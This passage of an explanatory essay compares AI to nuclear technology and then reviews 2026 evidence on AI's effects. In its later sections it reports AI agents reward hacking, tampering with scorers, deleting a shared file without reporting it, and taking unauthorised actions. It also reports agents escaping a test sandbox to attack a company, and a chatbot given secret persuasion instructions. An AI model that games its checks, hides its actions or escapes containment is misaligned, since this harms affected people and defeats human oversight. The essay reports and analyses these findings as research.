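Others answered that two very different things can be compared to make one specific point. Physics textbooks explain electromagnetic fields by comparing them to a shaken string, and nobody objects that fields lack a string's other properties. On this view, people should argue about the point being made, not the choice of comparison. Another reply was that the critics' alternative, extending current trends, also requires choosing which part of the past to extend.

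Defenders of the nuclear comparison are right that an analogy can be good even if the two things differ in other ways. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that AI taking over would be like a nuclear war because everyone would lose. His point is that even rivals share an interest in preventing a takeover, and that doesn't depend on chips resembling uranium.

But the critics describe a real habit, and people sometimes admit to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deliberately uses nuclear arms control as its main comparison, partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about it. It accepts that chemical weapons treaties also offer lessons, but says that several comparisons would fragment the argument. That choice sets aside the chemical weapons treaty, which is a closer match for AI in at least one important way because it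 lets inspectors into private companies' factories.

### "Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known recent comparison at Davos in January 2026. The American government was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei called this crazy and said, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives the rest of the remark, in which the seller boasts that Boeing made the casings.

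The part about Boeing makes the reasonable point that a company's profit does not justify a sale that seriously endangers the company's own country. But that point applies only if the chips are that dangerous. Amodei's critics mostly deny that they are, and comparing the chips to nuclear weapons assumes the critics are wrong.

The details don't match well either. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city on the day the buyer receives it, whereas a chip is one ingredient of a model that might later help someone attack computers, and the buyer already has other chips. A closer comparison would be selling uranium enrichment equipment to a country that already enriches some uranium.

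Huang told Patel that comparing AI to such things was "lunacy". Tom's Hardware reports that he later gave a different reason: he recommends Nvidia's chips to his children and to people he loves, but he doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. This shows that chips differ from bombs, which Amodei hadn't denied, but not that selling them in bulk to a rival is safe. Gardeners recommend ammonium nitrate fertiliser to their friends, yet governments still monitor large purchases because it can be made into explosives.

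Huang and Amodei both have money at stake. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese AI companies. But Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic, so Amodei was criticising one of his own backers.

### A test for any comparison

A reader who meets a new comparison between AI and nuclear technology can ask four questions about it:

1. What exactly does the speaker want me to conclude?
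2. What fact made that conclusion true of nuclear technology, and was it true?
3. Is the same fact true of AI?
4. Would another comparison that fits equally well lead to a different conclusion?

Someone with no technical training can usually answer the first two questions. The third may require asking a specialist, but it is much narrower than the question of whether AI is like the bomb.

The nuclear comparison supports the idea that countries should promise to warn each other about serious AI accidents. They made that promise about nuclear accidents in 1986, after the explosion at the Chernobyl power station. Warnings help because radioactivity crosses borders, and people who know it is coming can protect themselves, for instance by keeping children from drinking contaminated milk. Warnings could also help with some AI accidents. If a model escapes and begins attacking computers, other countries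 that hear in time can repair their software or take it offline.

Governments may be less likely to keep an agreement to report AI accidents than one to report nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactivity on their shoes. An AI accident might leave nothing for other countries to detect. A company that lost control of a model might keep quiet for as long as it could, as hacked companies often do. An agreement on AI accidents would therefore need some way to uncover unreported ones, such as protection for employees who speak up.

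## What AI systems in use show about capability and effect

Much of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns things that haven't happened yet, but by late 2026 researchers had measured several of AI's effects. For each effect, we can ask whether someone who knew only how the AI had performed in tests would have predicted it. Like the best-remembered old forecasts, a few striking cases can't show how often such predictions succeed, but they can show what else the person would have needed to know.

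### A broken signature scheme

A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method that lets a computer check who a message or website comes from. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the schemes now in use, so in 2022 the American standards agency NIST asked cryptographers to propose new ones. One proposal, HAWK, survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to attack HAWK.

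The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. For HAWK's smallest keys, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, an attack would take less than five minutes instead of almost 600 years. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, and would lose much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic told them.

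Someone who knew that the model could find mathematical flaws that experts had missed could have predicted that a proposed scheme would fail like this, because very little else had to happen. NIST publishes proposals so that people will try to break them, and anyone could check the attack by running it. Nobody had to replace any software, because nobody was using HAWK.

The same capability had no practical effect on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and Claude improved an attack on a weakened version with seven. The new attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, but the attacker would have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take over a million billion years at a billion a second. Claude also found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two current standards, which remain secure, according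 to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026). All three results fit the description "can find new attacks", so to predict how their effects would differ, a forecaster would also have needed to know how close each scheme was to breaking.

Even the capability was easy to underestimate. Claude at first reported that the known attacks on AES could not be improved, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new.

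The effect also depended on who had access to the model, which Anthropic had not released to the public. A criminal group with the same model and $100,000 could have found the flaw in HAWK and kept it secret, hoping that companies would adopt the scheme. The result might have been forged signatures instead of an orderly withdrawal.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Even if a chatbot can change many people's minds in one conversation, a company may not be able to change more by having its chatbot argue quietly for weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

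The researchers built a chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned the participants to three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

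The open conversation moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the shift may have been chance. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect an effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. The subject would probably come up even less often in ordinary use, because the researchers had paid people to use the chatbot and had chosen a subject connected with jobs and money. When too few people were encountering it, they added economic news and suggested questions.

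Rarity can't explain the whole gap, however. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. The open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If a covert argument had worked as well on everyone who heard one because of the experiment, the average effect would have been:

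0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

The measured effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have faded, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but the covert arguments could be weeks old by the time they measured theirs. In a separate test about social media, 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks, so fading probably explains only some of the difference.

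A forecaster didn't need to know anything about neural networks to learn how rarely people discuss policy with chatbots. On the researchers' platform, only 0.04 percent of conversations were about abortion. This case is evidence against predicting effects from a capability alone, but it doesn't show that predicting them required technical training.

The researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and told it to be subtle. A more determined company might have a larger effect, but it would also be easier to catch. Even with the researchers' restrained approach, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The experiment covered one issue, and a one-point shift could still decide a close election.

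### Beginners in a laboratory

By 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on some written biology tests, including tests of how to fix an experiment that had gone wrong. Many people worried that the models could help beginners make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models helped beginners in a real laboratory.

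In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. They worked alone, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. Everyone could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

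Four of the 77 beginners with AI (5 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (7 percent). Specialists and superforecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12 percent to 27 percent, and they overestimated how well both groups would do.

AI probably helped a little. People who had it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked at higher rates than people who didn't. 69 percent of those with AI succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a considerable benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the researchers would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

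The users' lack of skill is part of the explanation. Experts write the questions in biology tests and use the right technical terms, whereas beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

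But the models also made mistakes, often recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials. So the forecasters were partly wrong about the capability itself. High scores on written questions had made the models look better at guiding an experiment than they were.

The trial says little about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger and whose users have had more practice.

### Freelance projects and the wider economy

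The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The evidence for a rise in productivity is weaker than these figures alone might suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains in the United States "debatable and not large".

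The obvious explanation is that nobody had had time to do much with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, the same day Furman gave this assessment. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21 percent.

A low success rate may also save no money at all. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an attempt by an AI costs $50, and checking the result costs $200. A client who tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails will pay on average:

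cost = 250 + (1 − success rate) × 1,000

| AI's success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | $1,225 |
| 21 percent | $1,040 |
| 41.3 percent | $837 |

With these invented prices, the AI loses the client money if it succeeds less than a quarter of the time. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, it saves the client 16 percent. If such projects made up 5 percent of all costs in the economy and a quarter of clients switched, total costs would fall by 0.2 percent, which economists could easily miss in national statistics.

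People can use delay to explain any effect that fails to appear, so those who do should say where they expect gains first, for instance among companies that already use AI for work like the projects in the index. If those companies are no more productive after a few years, the index is probably missing something about real work, such as clients who keep changing their minds. Either result would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that effects depend on how people use a technology.

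AI has had a clearer effect on the economy through the building of data centres, which Furman estimates has raised American output by about 0.3 percent. This effect comes from the amount of computing that AI needs, so nobody could have worked it out from a list of tasks that AI can do. A layperson who knew what the data centres would cost could have predicted it without knowing what the computers were calculating.

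### Why some agents cheat more than others

Capability is an even worse predictor of what an AI agent does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Cheating by an agent, such as tampering with the program that scores its work, is usually called *reward hacking*. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

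| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences in capability may explain some of this. An agent that can't do a task honestly has more reason to cheat, and Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as the older Opus 5.

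Among the strongest models, however, capability explains much less about how often they cheat. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, though both are leading models released within days of each other. Fable 5.2 succeeded at about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but cheated equally often. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but it was not simply the most capable, since Fable 5.2 did better on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the skill to cheat, having completed all 12 tests in the hardest hacking exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

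The figures are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Small differences near the top of the table may therefore be chance, but the gap between 4 and 63 percent is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Training probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained on many tasks it could pass by cheating, without their usual efforts to prevent this. The model learned to cheat, and Faisal reports that the habit led to more serious misbehaviour outside training. This is better evidence than the table, because the models in the table differ in many ways besides how developers dealt with cheating.

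What AI systems do also depends on their setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, although their capabilities and training had not changed. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted as valid work, 94 percent of these agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

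Newer models don't always behave better. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in simulated security tests, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Such behaviour has already affected people outside the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Someone who knew how well the agents could hack would have known that they were able to escape and attack a company, but not that they would do so without being asked.

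Training therefore helps predict an agent's behavior here even when its capability is already known. Of two equally capable agents, the one that learned that cheating is rewarded is more likely to cheat. People who treat a superintelligence's algorithm as irrelevant would still need to know about its training to predict what it will try to do.

A layperson can partly overcome this by looking at measured behaviour. If real tasks were like Gray Swan's scenarios and each run were independent, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 100 tasks would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one case of cheating. With Fable 5.2 the chance would be over 98 percent. But Vaid's experiments show how much the rate can change when agents start working together. To predict behaviour in a new setting, it would help to know whether training taught a model to be honest or only to avoid the kinds of cheating its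 developers could detect.

What a model writes while it works sometimes gives outsiders clues that it is cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models and found that 72 percent of the episodes of cheating included an explicit justification, as quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). An outsider who read only the finished work could miss the cheating.

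### Where to find the missing facts

Capability went furthest towards predicting the effect in the case of HAWK. Each of the other cases turned on at least one further fact, and people could have learned most of these without studying how AI works:

| Case | What a forecaster also needed to know | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Who had access to the model, and whether anyone relied on HAWK | Anthropic and NIST |
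| Covert persuasion | The setting, especially how often people discuss policy with a chatbot | Records of how people use chatbots |
| Laboratory work | How skilled the users were, and how well the models could guide them | A trial with beginners |
| Productivity | How long companies take to adopt AI, and what they save | Surveys and company accounts |
| Cheating | How developers trained the agent, and the setting in which it works | Developers, and tests in similar settings |

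Knowing who will use an AI system doesn't make its effect easy to predict. The forecasters in the biology study knew that the participants were beginners and still expected AI to more than double their success rate. Researchers needed eight weeks in a laboratory to find out how little those beginners could do with the models' advice.
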